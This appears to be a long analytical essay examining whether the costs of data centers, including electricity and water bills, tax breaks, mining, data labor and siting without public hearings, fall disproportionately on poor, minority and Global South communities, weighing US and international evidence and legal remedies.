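The data used by Garimella and by Watten and Meeks end in 2024, before the biggest price increase reached customers. PJM Interconnection runs the grid in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states, including Virginia. It pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, at a price set by auction. That price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next year, according to the State of New Jersey (2026). The latest auction set the price at $325, the highest the rules allowed.

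Beer and colleagues attribute about half of the first jump to growing demand, mostly from data centers, and the rest to changed market rules, plant closures and other factors. PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centers, according to Utility Dive. PJM (2026) points out that customers won't pay the whole amount, because some utilities own plants or hold contracts that protect them from auction prices.

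Much of this money is for data centers that don't exist yet. Utility Dive reports that the monitor linked $6.5 billion of the December 2025 auction's costs to data centers, including $6.2 billion for ones that companies had not built. If some of those projects fail, households will have helped pay to keep power plants available for them.

Texas may see a similar increase. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if companies built all 371 data centers announced there for 2030. In its main case, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, which would add $16.40 to the monthly bill of a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase and new transmission for the rest. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26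 cents per kilowatt-hour, depending on which year's weather the model uses.

Many announced projects will fall through, but the increase wouldn't shrink in proportion. If only a quarter of the planned capacity were built, the wholesale part of the increase would still be 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents if all the capacity were built.

Allowing new gas plants beside the data centers would cut the total increase to 0.92 cents, but it would expose the neighbors to exhaust.

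### The same charge on different incomes

An extra $15 a month on an electricity bill comes to $180 a year. That is 0.9 percent of a $20,000 income but 0.12 percent of a $150,000 income, so the poorer household pays 7.5 times as large a share of its income. Richer households usually use more electricity, which narrows the gap. If the richer household used twice as much and paid an extra $30 a month, the charge would take 0.24 percent of its income, about a quarter of the poorer household's share.

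Moving a data center from a poor neighborhood to a rich suburb in the same utility's territory would spare the poor neighborhood the noise but leave its electricity bills unchanged. So the finding that data centers don't generally go to poor places doesn't show that poor people escape the cost.

Brown's *Rising Energy Costs Weigh Heaviest On Black Households* reports on a national study in which Black households spent a larger share of their income on energy than white households with the same income. Capital B puts the overall gap at 40 to 45 percent and attributes the part that income doesn't explain to older, less efficient housing and the legacy of redlining. If a white household spends 3 percent of its income on electricity and a Black household spends 4.3 percent, a 5 percent price increase takes another 0.15 percent of the white household's income and 0.22 percent of the Black household's.

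EESI, a nonprofit that informs policymakers about energy, goes further under the heading "Disadvantaged Communities Are Footing the Bill", saying that low-income, renting, Black and Hispanic households spend up to 20 percent of their income on energy, compared with 3 percent for higher-income households. The 20 percent figure describes the worst cases, and neither figure isolates how much data centers added to what households already spend.

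No study seems to have measured how much data centers have changed bills for customers of different incomes or races. Poor households spend a larger share of their income on electricity, so any increase very likely hits them hardest relative to their income. If Watten and colleagues are right that data centers lowered rates, poor households gained the most relative to their income. The same would be true of a price change from any other cause, such as wildfire protection, so the inequality is not specific to AI.

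### Water

Water systems are often much smaller than electric utilities, so fewer customers share the cost of an expansion. A data center's water demand depends on how it is cooled. The Pacific Institute (2026) reports withdrawals ranging from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons a day, so a national average is a poor guide for any one town.

The hottest days strain a water system most. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that many US communities lack the spare capacity to meet data centers' peak demand. Suppose a town of 10,000 households uses 4 million gallons on an average day. A data center averages 1 million but needs 4 million in a heat wave, and the larger pipes and treatment plant cost $3 million a year. If the town recovers that money through its price per gallon, the data center pays $600,000 because it uses a fifth of the water. The households, which didn't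 need the new equipment, pay the other $2.4 million, or $240 each.

Data centers can also be cooled without water, but this takes more electricity. The town's water customers then avoid the cost, but electricity customers may pay more and people downwind of power plants may breathe more pollution.

WRI, an environmental research organization, reports that two-thirds of the data centers built or in development since 2022 are in water-stressed areas. Scott's figure for US data centers in general is a fifth, but definitions of water stress vary, so the difference may not reflect a shift toward dry places.

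In their revised paper, Alvarez and colleagues find that withdrawals from public water supplies rise and stay higher in counties where data centers grow. This is good evidence of greater water use, but it doesn't show that anyone ran short of water, or which customers paid.

The documented US cases are mostly disputes about future water supply. Two communities in Arizona rejected data centers amid public opposition over water, according to E&E News' *Thirsty data centers fuel local angst over water infrastructure*. WRI describes residents near an overdrawn aquifer in South Carolina who sought limits on how much groundwater data centers could take. Nobody seems to have measured how much data centers have raised household water rates across many utilities, or whether the increase fell more on poor or minority customers.

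Any increase would add to an existing problem, since the Environmental Protection Agency estimates that 12 to 19 million US households lack affordable water services. Ren (2026) presented this figure to Vermont legislators in *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers*. He also gave an example of a company paying for infrastructure itself, Amazon, which announced $400 million in February 2026 to upgrade public water systems for its data centers in Louisiana.

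### Tax revenue and tax breaks

Few places can expect as much tax revenue from data centers as Loudoun County gets, but a single campus can still matter a great deal to a small place. Meta's data center in DeKalb, Illinois, paid $31.5 million in local taxes, according to Scott. That is nearly $800 for each of DeKalb's roughly 40,000 residents, while the same sum in Chicago would be about $12 per resident.

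State tax breaks offset some of the gain, often at the expense of people who didn't share in it. The nearly $1 billion in sales tax that Virginia gave up is about $115 per resident, including residents of poor counties that have no data centers and get none of Loudoun's property tax. It is also about $56,000 for each of the 17,900 people who worked in data center operations in Virginia in 2023, by an industry group's count. These figures overstate the loss, because without the exemption some companies would have built in another state and Virginia wouldn't have collected their tax.

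Other states ask for few jobs in return. Kansas exempts a data center from sales tax if it invests at least $250 million and creates 20 jobs within two years of opening, or one job for every $12.5 million invested. Scott also cites the advocacy group Good Jobs First, which found that 36 states subsidize data centers but only 11 disclose which companies receive the money. Residents of the other 25 can't easily check whether a project brings in more money than it costs.

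Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta is building its Hyperion campus, will be an important test of whether a rural host can do well. In 2025 Louisiana changed its laws to classify data centers as serving an "industrial purpose", which could qualify them for tax incentives that the state has traditionally used to attract factories. A large investment there may therefore produce much less local revenue than its size suggests. The parish's gains will depend on the terms Meta gets and how long any tax breaks last.

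### Jobs and house prices in cities and the countryside

Most data center jobs end when construction does. A typical project employs 1,500 construction workers, and the studies Scott cites found 12 to 30 construction jobs for every permanent one. Rural data centers often employ fewer than 100 permanent workers, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*.

Researchers disagree about how many other jobs follow. Yue and Zeng compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none, and found that employment eventually rose by about 3.5 percent, or 1,750 jobs in a county with 50,000. Brookings estimates that a first large data center brings a typical county only 100 to 200 jobs and leaves wages unchanged. Its researchers note that data center counties were already growing faster than others, so a comparison that ignores this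 overstates the effect of data centers by counting jobs that would have come anyway. Yue and Zeng's larger figure may include some of this growth, or it may include jobs in other industries that the Brookings estimate leaves out.

Almost all the gain that Yue and Zeng found was in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1 percent and wages by 5.5 percent. Elsewhere the effect on both was negligible, although Georgia Tech reports a small fall in unemployment. Cities already have the contractors, engineers and suppliers that a data center needs, while rural counties have to bring them in. Developers plan to build many of the new campuses in rural areas, where these findings suggest they will do little for employment or wages.

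A county's new jobs may not benefit the urban neighborhoods that host colocation facilities, because they can go to engineers and contractors who live elsewhere. The property tax from a small building is also a tiny part of a big city's budget. A hyperscale campus usually brings in much more tax, which is shared among fewer people, as in DeKalb. Rural hosts therefore probably gain more tax revenue per resident but fewer jobs, while the neighbors of an urban data center may get little of either. No study seems to have tested this by comparing neighborhoods.

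Rising house prices make the gains more unequal. Alvarez and colleagues found that by 2020, a 2.7-fold increase in data center revenue had raised a county's house prices by about 18 percent of their 1995 level. The effect was still about 14 percent when they compared counties within the same state, so this result is much firmer than the one for electricity. Brookings found a smaller increase of 2 to 5 percent. Higher prices make homeowners wealthier but raise costs for renters and first-time buyers. Poor and Black households are less likely to own their homes, so a county can become richer on average while many of them fall behind. Prices right beside a noisy data center could fall even as the county's average rises.

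### Separate rates and benefits agreements

Regulators have begun putting very large electricity users on separate rates, known as large-load tariffs. Beer and colleagues count at least 38 new tariffs since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. Typical terms include a minimum monthly payment, a contribution to construction costs, a contract of more than ten years and a fee for leaving early.

These terms protect other customers if a project falls short of its plans. Suppose a utility spends $200 million on power lines for a data center and expects to recover the money over 20 years at $10 million a year, ignoring interest. If the company leaves after three years, $170 million remains unpaid, and the utility will try to collect it from its other customers. A 20-year minimum payment or an exit fee would keep the company responsible for that debt.

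Most of the tariffs are too new for anyone to know how well they work, which Beer and colleagues list as an open question. The tariffs deal better with the cost of new lines than with wholesale prices. In the main Texas case, households would still pay 1.12 cents more per kilowatt-hour even if data centers paid for all the new transmission. A rule that left data centers out when dividing up transmission costs would raise the total increase for households from 1.64 to 1.87 cents.

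In March 2026, seven technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to protect other customers from price increases. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's market monitor, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep it under PJM's current rules, because data centers and households buy capacity in the same auction. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in separate auctions under 15-year contracts. Either change would address the increase in capacity prices, which a tariff for lines and substations can't do.

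Some states are also cutting their tax breaks. Minnesota ended its sales tax exemption on data centers' electricity in 2025, and Iowa limited its exemption for new data centers to 10 or 15 years. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium on data centers in 2026 but signed a law that bars state tax incentives for them.

None of these measures pays the people who live near a data center, but a community benefits agreement between the developer and local residents can. No study seems to have measured whether such agreements leave residents better off. How much residents gain depends largely on how the agreement defines the payment. A one-time fee, like the $5 million that Clarksdale wants, can run out long before the data center closes. A share of the property tax, like the quarter that Memphis reserves for communities within five miles, lasts as long as the owner pays tax, but it shrinks as the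 servers lose value and disappears if the city grants an exemption.

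## The claim beyond the United States

In the global version of the claim, rich countries (the Global North) benefit from using AI and owning the companies that sell it, while poorer countries (the Global South) supply minerals and cheap labor, host data centers that use scarce water, and receive the discarded equipment. Many writers call this a form of colonialism. *Artificial intelligence colonialism* describes AI as "digital colonialism" that concentrates wealth among an elite, mostly in the Global North. Mongabay (2025), an environmental news outlet, reports that people in the Global South see AI computing as a new extractive colonialism. Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, traces raw materials and data work across borders in two case studies and concludes that the AI industry perpetuates global inequalities it inherited.

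### What "disproportionately" rests on

In the best-known comparison, the AI Now Institute wrote in 2023 that the environmental harms of computing fall disproportionately on marginalized communities, in a manner that "reenacts historical practices of settler colonialism and racial capitalism". In settler colonialism, newcomers permanently take indigenous people's land. Racial capitalism is the idea that businesses profit from racial inequality. The institute's sources for this claim are Max Liboiron's book *Pollution Is Colonialism* and the *Stochastic Parrots* paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. The paper's argument is about climate change, so it supports the comparison for carbon emissions but not for mining or water.

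Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) make a stronger claim in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an expert assessment for the German Informatics Society. They write that environmental harm "disproportionately falls on marginalized communities" while a few resource-rich actors collect the benefits. They cite the AI Now Institute's sentence as a comparison of regions, although it was about communities.

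Their chapter on distribution relies mostly on other overviews of the subject, and it cites one of them, by Falk and colleagues (2024), more than a dozen times. The figures in the chapter don't measure a disproportionate burden from AI:

- The Democratic Republic of Congo produces over 70 percent of the world's cobalt. This covers cobalt for every use.
- Recyclers formally process only about 20 percent of the world's electronic waste. This covers all electronics.
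- In 2020, 4 percent of the energy at Google's data center in Singapore was carbon-free, compared with 94 percent in Finland. Both countries are rich.

Schön and colleagues acknowledge that the harms are hard to quantify beyond case studies, because researchers struggle to attribute them to AI or to particular companies. They also list the limits of their method, including that a single author selected the literature. The word "disproportionately" in their summary reflects agreement among reviewers and a number of real cases, but nobody has measured AI's harm in one group and compared it with another.

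### Most data centers are in rich countries

The United States had more than 5,400 data centers in 2024 and all of Africa had fewer than 150, according to a student project at UCLA. If these counts are roughly right, the United States has about 160 times as many data centers per person as Africa. The students used a dataset from Kaggle, a website where anyone can share data, and there seems to be no authoritative count by country. The US count is plausible because it is close to the 5,291 in the redlining report, but the project's estimate of 63,000 new US data centers a year is implausible because it is more than ten times the number that exist.

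Rich countries host most data centers, so if hosting one is a burden, they bear most of it. This is evidence against the global claim. In Ireland, data centers used 21 percent of the country's electricity in 2024. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) links delays in building homes in London to limited grid capacity where data centers compete for power.

The same count supports the claim as it applies to benefits. Construction work, tax revenue and fast connections go largely to the places that have data centers. An average of 48 percent of people use the internet in countries with no data centers, compared with nearly 88 percent in countries with more than 100. Wealth probably explains most of that gap, but people without internet access get little direct use from AI, wherever the servers are.

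Counting data centers can also understate the burden in hot, dry places. Schön and colleagues cite estimates that efficient data centers in cool climates use less than 1 liter of water per kilowatt-hour, while those in hot, arid conditions can use up to 9. A poor country with few data centers could therefore still have a serious local water problem. But climate is not a reliable indicator of poverty, since parts of rich countries, such as Arizona, are also hot and dry.

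### Cerrillos, Chile

One of the best-known community fights against a data center over water took place in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in Santiago. In July 2019, Chile's environmental assessment service began reviewing a $200 million data center that Google wanted to build there. MOSACAT, a local group of water activists, went through the 347-page application and found that the cooling system could use 169 liters of drinking water a second. Chile was then about nine years into a severe drought.

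According to the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), an environmental court in Santiago, the authorities rejected an August 2019 request for a formal public consultation because it came too late. They approved the project in February 2020, and 14 residents and the municipality went to court. In February 2022 the company proposed cooling the servers with air, which would end its use of groundwater from three wells. The municipality and 13 of the residents then dropped their claims, but one resident, Claudia Fuentes Lizama, continued with hers.

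The court ruled partly in her favor on February 26, 2024. According to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate lawsuits, the judges assessed the original water-cooled design because the later change was not binding on that project's evaluation. They found that the authorities had not adequately ruled out significant harm to the water supply. The authorities had to redo the assessment and consider how climate change could affect the aquifer under the worst conditions. Later that year, Google told the authorities it would not continue with the project approved in 2020 and would redesign it with air cooling, Knobloch reports in *Potential environmental impact*.

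Google never built the water-cooled version, so it took no water from anyone in Cerrillos. But the residents established that the government had approved the project without properly checking the risk.

The case became more widely known through Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which originally stated that the data center could use more than a thousand times as much water as the entire population of Cerrillos. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, pointed out that this would leave each resident with about 0.2 liters a day, far less than people need to drink. Hao traced the mistake to a Chilean government document that gave residents' water use in liters when the figures were in cubic meters, each of which is 1,000 liters:

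- The data center's maximum was 169 liters a second, or about 5.33 billion liters a year.
- With the wrong unit, residents used about 5.1 million liters in 2019, and the data center could use 1,045 times as much.
- With the right unit, residents used about 5.1 billion liters, and the data center could use 1.045 times as much.

The corrected book says that the data center could use more water than the whole population. Masley objects that this comparison assumes the permitted maximum of 169 liters a second. A Google site in Oregon with a similar permit used about 20 percent of its allowance, so he estimates that the Cerrillos data center would have used 22 percent as much water as the residents, or about 3 percent of the supply of a water system that serves some 650,000 people. Hao kept the maximum because researchers don't agree on how much to discount it, and because companies can ask for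 more later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon, in Spain, to raise the limit for three existing data centers by 48 percent.

One site in Oregon is weak evidence of how much a data center in Santiago would use, and a permit limit shows only the maximum allowed. The most anyone can say is that the data center would probably have used between a fifth of what the residents use and slightly more than all of it.

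Neither comparison shows whether the project would have done harm. According to the ruling, the company held rights to groundwater from three wells, so the harm would depend mainly on how much water the aquifer could spare during a long drought. Taking three percent of a city's supply might be too much in a dry decade, even if it would be harmless in a wet one.

The residents' case does not depend on the thousandfold error in Hao's book. They objected in 2019 to a figure from Google's own application, and the court ruled before the book came out in 2025. But the error badly misled anyone who used the book's original figure to show how much water data centers take around the world. Hao also corrected a global projection that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027. The study she cited gave that range for withdrawals, and Masley notes that only about a tenth of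 the water would evaporate. Most of the rest passes through power plants and returns to its source.

Masley sees water use like this as part of a trade in which a country accepts some demand on its water in return for taxable industry. Marciniak writes that people everywhere may enjoy the digital benefits while residents with little influence bear the burdens. Such a trade can benefit Chile as a whole and still harm the people who depend on one aquifer. In Cerrillos, the environmental authorities accepted the trade, but the municipality went to court to stop it.

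### Drought in Querétaro

It is harder to find evidence that a data center has left people in a poorer country short of water. In 2024, the state of Querétaro, a hub of Mexico's data center industry, had its worst drought in a century. Mongabay reports that the drought affected 17 of the state's 18 municipalities and damaged crops and communities.

These effects were real, but drought would have hurt farmers even if the state had no data centers. To show that data centers made the harm worse, researchers would need to know how much water the centers took, from which wells, and whether nearby households then ran short. Statewide totals are not enough, because data centers could, hypothetically, use 0.5 percent of a state's water and still take 30 percent of what one village's aquifer can supply.

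Schön and colleagues cite fieldwork by Valdivia (2024) that comes closer to direct evidence. Valdivia described communities that faced water shortages because of data center cooling, while others celebrated the industry's arrival in rural areas. Fieldwork can show that people lack water and how they cope, but separating the effect of cooling from that of drought, farming and leaking pipes requires measurements that companies and water authorities often don't publish.

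### Mines, chip factories and waste

People who live near mines often suffer serious harm. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, mining for tantalum, a metal used in electronic components, has caused deforestation and landslides and released radioactive substances into rivers and lakes. Tin mining in the Indonesian province of Bangka Belitung has damaged water quality and coral reefs. The global claim is well supported on where much of this damage happens, but much less so on how much of it AI causes.

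Schön and colleagues use Congo's share of world cobalt production as evidence about AI, but cobalt isn't in their own list of the main materials in a server. Most cobalt goes into batteries, including those in phones and electric cars. Data centers have backup batteries too, but the production figure doesn't show how much cobalt those batteries use.

A standard server contains about 1 kilogram of copper and 0.3 grams of tantalum, so ten million of them would contain about 10,000 tonnes of copper and 3 tonnes of tantalum. The world's mines produce more than 20 million tonnes of copper and roughly 2,000 tonnes of tantalum a year, so the servers would account for about 0.05 percent of a year's output of copper and 0.15 percent of a year's output of tantalum.

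AI servers need more metal than standard ones, especially copper for power and cooling, but manufacturers don't publish full lists of materials. The calculation also leaves out buildings and power lines. Even if each AI server used 20 times as much of both metals, ten million of them would account for only about 1 percent of the copper and 3 percent of the tantalum. AI's share of the harm is probably small for now, though it could grow quickly.

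Making chips puts a burden on richer places. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC withdrew an estimated 105 billion liters of water in 2022, about 20 times the maximum that Google sought in Cerrillos, and discharged 71 billion liters of wastewater. Its chips go into all kinds of electronics, so AI is responsible for only part of this. China also complicates the division between rich users and poor suppliers, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in hard drives and cooling equipment, and its companies make some of the leading AI models.

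The argument about waste has a similar problem with attribution. A review of Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* in Turning Point Mag (2024) describes discarded devices that end up in dumps, typically in the Global South. Its example is the smartphone, which lasts an average of 4.7 years, but people would throw away smartphones without generative AI. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (Farid, Towkee and Nasreen, 2026) cites a projection from a United Nations University institute that AI could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year. The world produced about 62 million tonnes in 2022, so even the top of that projection would be about 4 percent of that total.

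Where AI's share of electronic waste ends up matters as much as its size. Studies have found lead and mercury in soil and food near informal recycling sites, but large companies may resell or recycle old servers through different channels than those used for old phones. Researchers would have to track retired servers to find out who is exposed to pollution from them.

### Data work

The link between AI and the harm is clearest for data work. Companies pay people to label images, text and other material to train AI models, and most of these jobs would not exist without AI. Okolo (2025) counts exploitative labor practices in this work among the harms already affecting countries outside the rich world. In the expert assessment, an engineer at a company that makes waste-sorting robots told Schön and colleagues that some competitors send images for labeling to "some cheap-labor country".

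Low pay alone doesn't show that AI has made workers worse off. Suppose a labeler earns $2 an hour in a city where similar office jobs pay $1.50, and the same work would cost the company $15 an hour in its home country. The worker earns 50 cents an hour more than in a similar local job, while the company saves $13. The worker could be better off and still not get a fair share of the savings. Job security and exposure to disturbing material would also matter.

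### Marginalized compared with whom

US studies compare neighborhoods by income or race, but neither measure works the same way across countries. Nearly everyone in the Democratic Republic of Congo is Black, so comparing districts by the Black share of their population would not distinguish the Congolese people who live beside the mines from those who don't. Ethnicity, indigenous status or secure rights to land would be more useful measures there.

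Income can even reverse the answer, as in this invented example:

| Place | Average income there | National average | Poor within its country? | Poor by world standards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town beside a data center in a rich country | $30,000 | $60,000 | Yes | No |
| Town beside a mine in a poor country | $4,000 | $3,000 | No | Yes |

The data center burdens the poor and the mine does not if the people affected are compared with others in their own country, but a comparison with the whole world reverses the result. The same problem arises in Cerrillos. The World Bank classifies Chile as a high-income country, so a comparison between countries would count the residents of Cerrillos among the rich. To show that they are marginalized, a researcher would have to compare them with other people in Santiago.

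Schön and colleagues use both standards at once, placing the burdens of mining and water use mainly in low- and middle-income countries and in disadvantaged parts of rich ones. But low- and middle-income countries alone have more than four-fifths of the world's people, so harm distributed at random among people would fall mostly there. A finding that 80 percent of AI's environmental harm occurs in those countries would not show that they bear a disproportionate share.

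## Who gets a say, and what the argument achieves in law and politics

In Cerrillos, a single remaining plaintiff made the authorities redo their assessment. In the United States, residents' first chance to object is usually a local public hearing, and many never get one.

### Who gets a hearing

Researchers at Harvard built a tool called Zoned Out to compare data center projects that had a public hearing before construction with those that did not. According to ABC News, the communities that had a hearing are nearly 80 percent white on average, while those without one are about 60 percent people of color. Communities blocked 66 percent of the projects that had a hearing, while 80 percent of the projects without one won approval.

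The average US census tract is about 58 percent white, so communities that had a hearing are much whiter than average and those that didn't are much less white. ABC News reports that officials approved "dozens" of AI data centers without a hearing, but it doesn't give the number of projects. If 50 projects had a hearing, the 66 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. If 500 did, the margin would be about 4. The gap in outcomes is too wide for either margin to explain, but it doesn't show that hearings stop data centers.

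One reason is zoning. Where data centers are a "by right" use, a project that meets the zoning rules goes ahead without a hearing, according to the National League of Cities (2025). A hearing usually comes first if the project needs a special exception or conditional permit. AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits* adds that officials can't attach conditions to a by-right project. The Zoned Out figures therefore partly compare places where officials could refuse a project with places where they couldn't and a hearing would have made little difference.

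Contested projects may also be likelier to get a hearing, because angry residents demand one. In this invented example, hearings have no effect at all:

- Opposition is strong at 100 projects and weak at another 100. Strong opposition stops 80 percent of projects and weak opposition stops 10 percent, with or without a hearing.
- Officials hold hearings for 80 of the strongly opposed projects and 20 of the weakly opposed ones.
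- Of the 100 projects with a hearing, 64 + 2 = 66 fail. Of the 100 without one, 16 + 8 = 24 fail.

These results are close to the real ones. Hearings probably help, since they give opponents a date to organize around, but the comparison can't show how much.

Zoning could also produce the racial gap. A company generally needs a rezoning, and therefore a hearing, to build on farmland, where the neighbors are often white. It may need neither to take over an industrial lot in a city, which is why Memphis residents couldn't use zoning against xAI. If officials once zoned Black neighborhoods for industry, that decision now also deprives the residents of a hearing. This supports the structural argument and doesn't require today's officials to be prejudiced.

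The AI Now Institute, one of the advocates, recommends allowing data centers only in areas zoned for heavy industry. That would protect most homes but send the centers to districts like Bayview-Hunters Point, whose residents already live with more industry than other people in their city. The institute's proposal to require conditional permits would at least give those residents a hearing.

Residents can get a hearing without changing the decision. In Bessemer, Alabama, which is nearly 70 percent Black, opponents filled the council chamber, and the council still voted 5–2 to rezone the land, according to Word In Black (2025).

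Recent rule changes could show what hearings achieve. In March 2025, Loudoun County began requiring special exceptions for data centers in its industrial districts, but it let certain applications accepted before February 12 continue under the old rules, according to a Maryland General Assembly document. Researchers could compare approval rates before and after that date, although developers who feared a hearing may have rushed to file early. Kansas City, which is much poorer than Loudoun, ended by-right approval for larger data centers in January 2026 (Britschgi 2026).

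The difference in outcomes, whatever causes it, affects who ends up living next to a data center. Suppose developers propose 60 projects in mostly white places that hold hearings and 40 in less white places that don't. At the Zoned Out rates, about 20 of the first group and 32 of the second would go ahead. The less white places would get 40 percent of the proposals but 61 percent of the finished data centers. Data centers could therefore be built disproportionately in less white places even though developers' plans favor slightly whiter areas.

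### Who resists, and who wins

The idea that developers follow the path of least resistance assumes that poor communities resist less. In spring 2026, two writers in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* disagreed about who opposes data centers. Holly Buck, a sociologist, attributed the opposition to educated middle-class people, and Aaron Regunberg of the advocacy group Public Citizen attributed it to working-class communities. Geoff Holtzman, a philosopher and data scientist, then matched 1,479 operating, proposed and canceled data centers to census data in what he called a "non-rigorous study", *Data Center Blocking Ain't Class Warfare* (2026).

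*Working class neighborhoods are resisting data centers* (Merchant, 2026) reports that opponents resisted 19.0 percent of data centers in the poorest quarter of tracts in Holtzman's dataset and 3.8 percent in the richest. Median incomes run from $8,000 to $72,000 in the poorest quarter and from $133,000 to $250,000 in the richest. The tracts in the dataset are richer than the country as a whole, where the median household income is about $77,000, so the poorest quarter includes many ordinary working-class areas as well as very poor ones.

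Part of the gap may come from the age of the data centers. Tracts with operating data centers have a median income of $105,000, compared with $89,000 for tracts with proposed ones, and many of the operating ones opened before anyone was protesting. Holtzman doesn't make clear whether his resistance rates include these older data centers. If they do, the rates could differ even if rich and poor were equally willing to fight. Suppose opponents resist 20 percent of new proposals everywhere and no old data centers. If old data centers made up 80 percent of the total in the richest tracts and 5 percent in the poorest, the resistance rates would be 4 and 19 percent. A split that extreme is unlikely, but a milder one could explain some of the gap.

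The figures also describe the tract where a data center would stand, but protesters may live elsewhere in the county. When the site is cheap farmland, many of the campaign's members can come from the nearest prosperous town.

Even with these weaknesses, the analysis is evidence against the claim that developers can count on poor communities not to resist. About 27 percent of the resistance efforts were associated with a canceled or suspended project, and the odds of cancellation were six times higher where residents fought, according to TechRadar's *The working class are rallying to oppose data centers*. Holtzman attributes the higher cancellation rate in low-income areas entirely to resistance, but a simple comparison can't establish that. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers, cautions that power supply, regulation and the market also delay or stop projects.

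A narrower form of the path-of-least-resistance argument may still be true. Developers choose sites before they know who will object, so they may have chosen places where they expected little resistance, even though the past two years have proved those expectations wrong. They may also have expected little resistance from Black communities in particular. Holtzman's published results can't test that possibility because they cover income and education but not race.

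*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) provides contrary evidence. The study, done for Carbon Direct, a consulting firm that advises companies on carbon emissions, examined 46 AI projects that opponents stopped or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026. Only four were in areas that rank in the top fifth of the country for people of color, and only two were in the top fifth for low-income residents. Gutierrez concludes that the communities most at risk are "almost entirely absent" from the record of success.

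The study covers only victories, so it can't show how often such communities lose. Four of the 46 victories were in areas with that many people of color, about as many as expected if a tenth of all AI projects were proposed there. The summary also calls the winning communities "slightly whiter" than the country, but only 21 of the 46 had fewer people of color than the median community. There is firmer evidence that they are somewhat better off, since 28 had a smaller share of low-income residents.

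Holtzman and Gutierrez could both be right if resistance is common in moderate-income working-class areas and rarer or less successful in the poorest ones. Their studies define the neighborhood and the outcome differently, so this is only a guess.

Poor communities may need a great deal of outside help to win. Residents of Pittsylvania County, Virginia, had such help when they defeated a proposed campus, as did the residents who won in Colleton County. The area around the Pittsylvania site, which would have had a 3,500-megawatt gas plant, is poorer than 86 percent of neighborhoods nationwide. The local NAACP, the Sierra Club and the Southern Environmental Law Center backed the opponents. Three days before the vote, the law center released a Harvard study that put the plant's cumulative health costs at $625 million. The county board refused to let the developer withdraw and then rejected the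 rezoning six to one.

Secrecy provoked opposition in most of the seven projects that Gutierrez studied closely, whatever the residents' income. In Warrenton, Virginia, residents sued for public records, and voters removed all four council members who had approved an Amazon data center. A court later ruled the permit illegal. Procedural complaints like these are easier to prove than a claim about unequal harm, because residents only have to show that officials hid information or skipped steps.

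### The November 2026 ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, 21 of them in Ohio (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Five Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, banned all data centers, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Across all the measures, 77 percent of voters rejected data center development, and more than half began as citizen initiatives (Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

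The places that voted were on average more than 83 percent white and less than 5 percent Black, according to ABC News, while the tracts where companies plan to build average 60 percent white. But half the measures were in one state, and of the ten states with measures, only Florida is in the South, where more than half of Black Americans live. Virginia and Georgia, two of the biggest data center states, had none. Differences in state rules on local initiatives probably explain much of the racial gap. Counting each small Ohio town as much as a city in the average also adds to it.

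Atlanta, where Black residents are the largest group, approved a ban earlier in the year, according to the Miami Herald, so the vote doesn't show that Black communities care less about data centers or can't stop them. In Monterey Park, California, where most residents are Asian American, 86 percent of voters backed a ban. Unequal access to ballot measures could still shift the burden. If dozens of mostly white towns ban data centers, developers will look harder at places whose residents have no way to force a vote.

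### What civil rights law can reach

A disparate-impact claim challenges a policy that harms one group much more than another, even if nobody intended it to. Usually, the people bringing the claim must first show that a particular policy causes the disparity. The other side must then show that the policy serves a legitimate need. The claim can still succeed if a less discriminatory policy would serve that need just as well. For example, a state that exempts temporary turbines from pollution permits might have to explain why it couldn't require controls on turbines near homes.

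This suits the structural argument, which is about unequal results, not motives. But federal courts have mostly closed this route. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, including state environmental agencies. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's English-only driving test, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, not to enforce Title VI rules against disparate impact.

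On April 19, 2001, a federal judge blocked the air permit for a cement plant in a mostly Black and Hispanic part of Camden, New Jersey, because the state had not considered the discriminatory effect. The Supreme Court decided *Sandoval* five days later, and an appeals court relied on it to reverse the Camden ruling before the end of the year.

Proving intent is much harder. Robert Bullard gathered his evidence on Houston's landfills for a 1979 lawsuit over a new one. The judge refused to block the new landfill because the residents had not shown that officials acted out of racial prejudice. A national odds ratio can't supply that proof, though a company's private siting memo might today.

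Residents could still complain to a federal agency, which could investigate and threaten to withhold money, but that option has also narrowed. In 2024 a federal judge barred the Environmental Protection Agency from enforcing disparate-impact requirements under Title VI in Louisiana, where Meta is building its Hyperion data center. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop giving priority to disparate-impact enforcement, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules.

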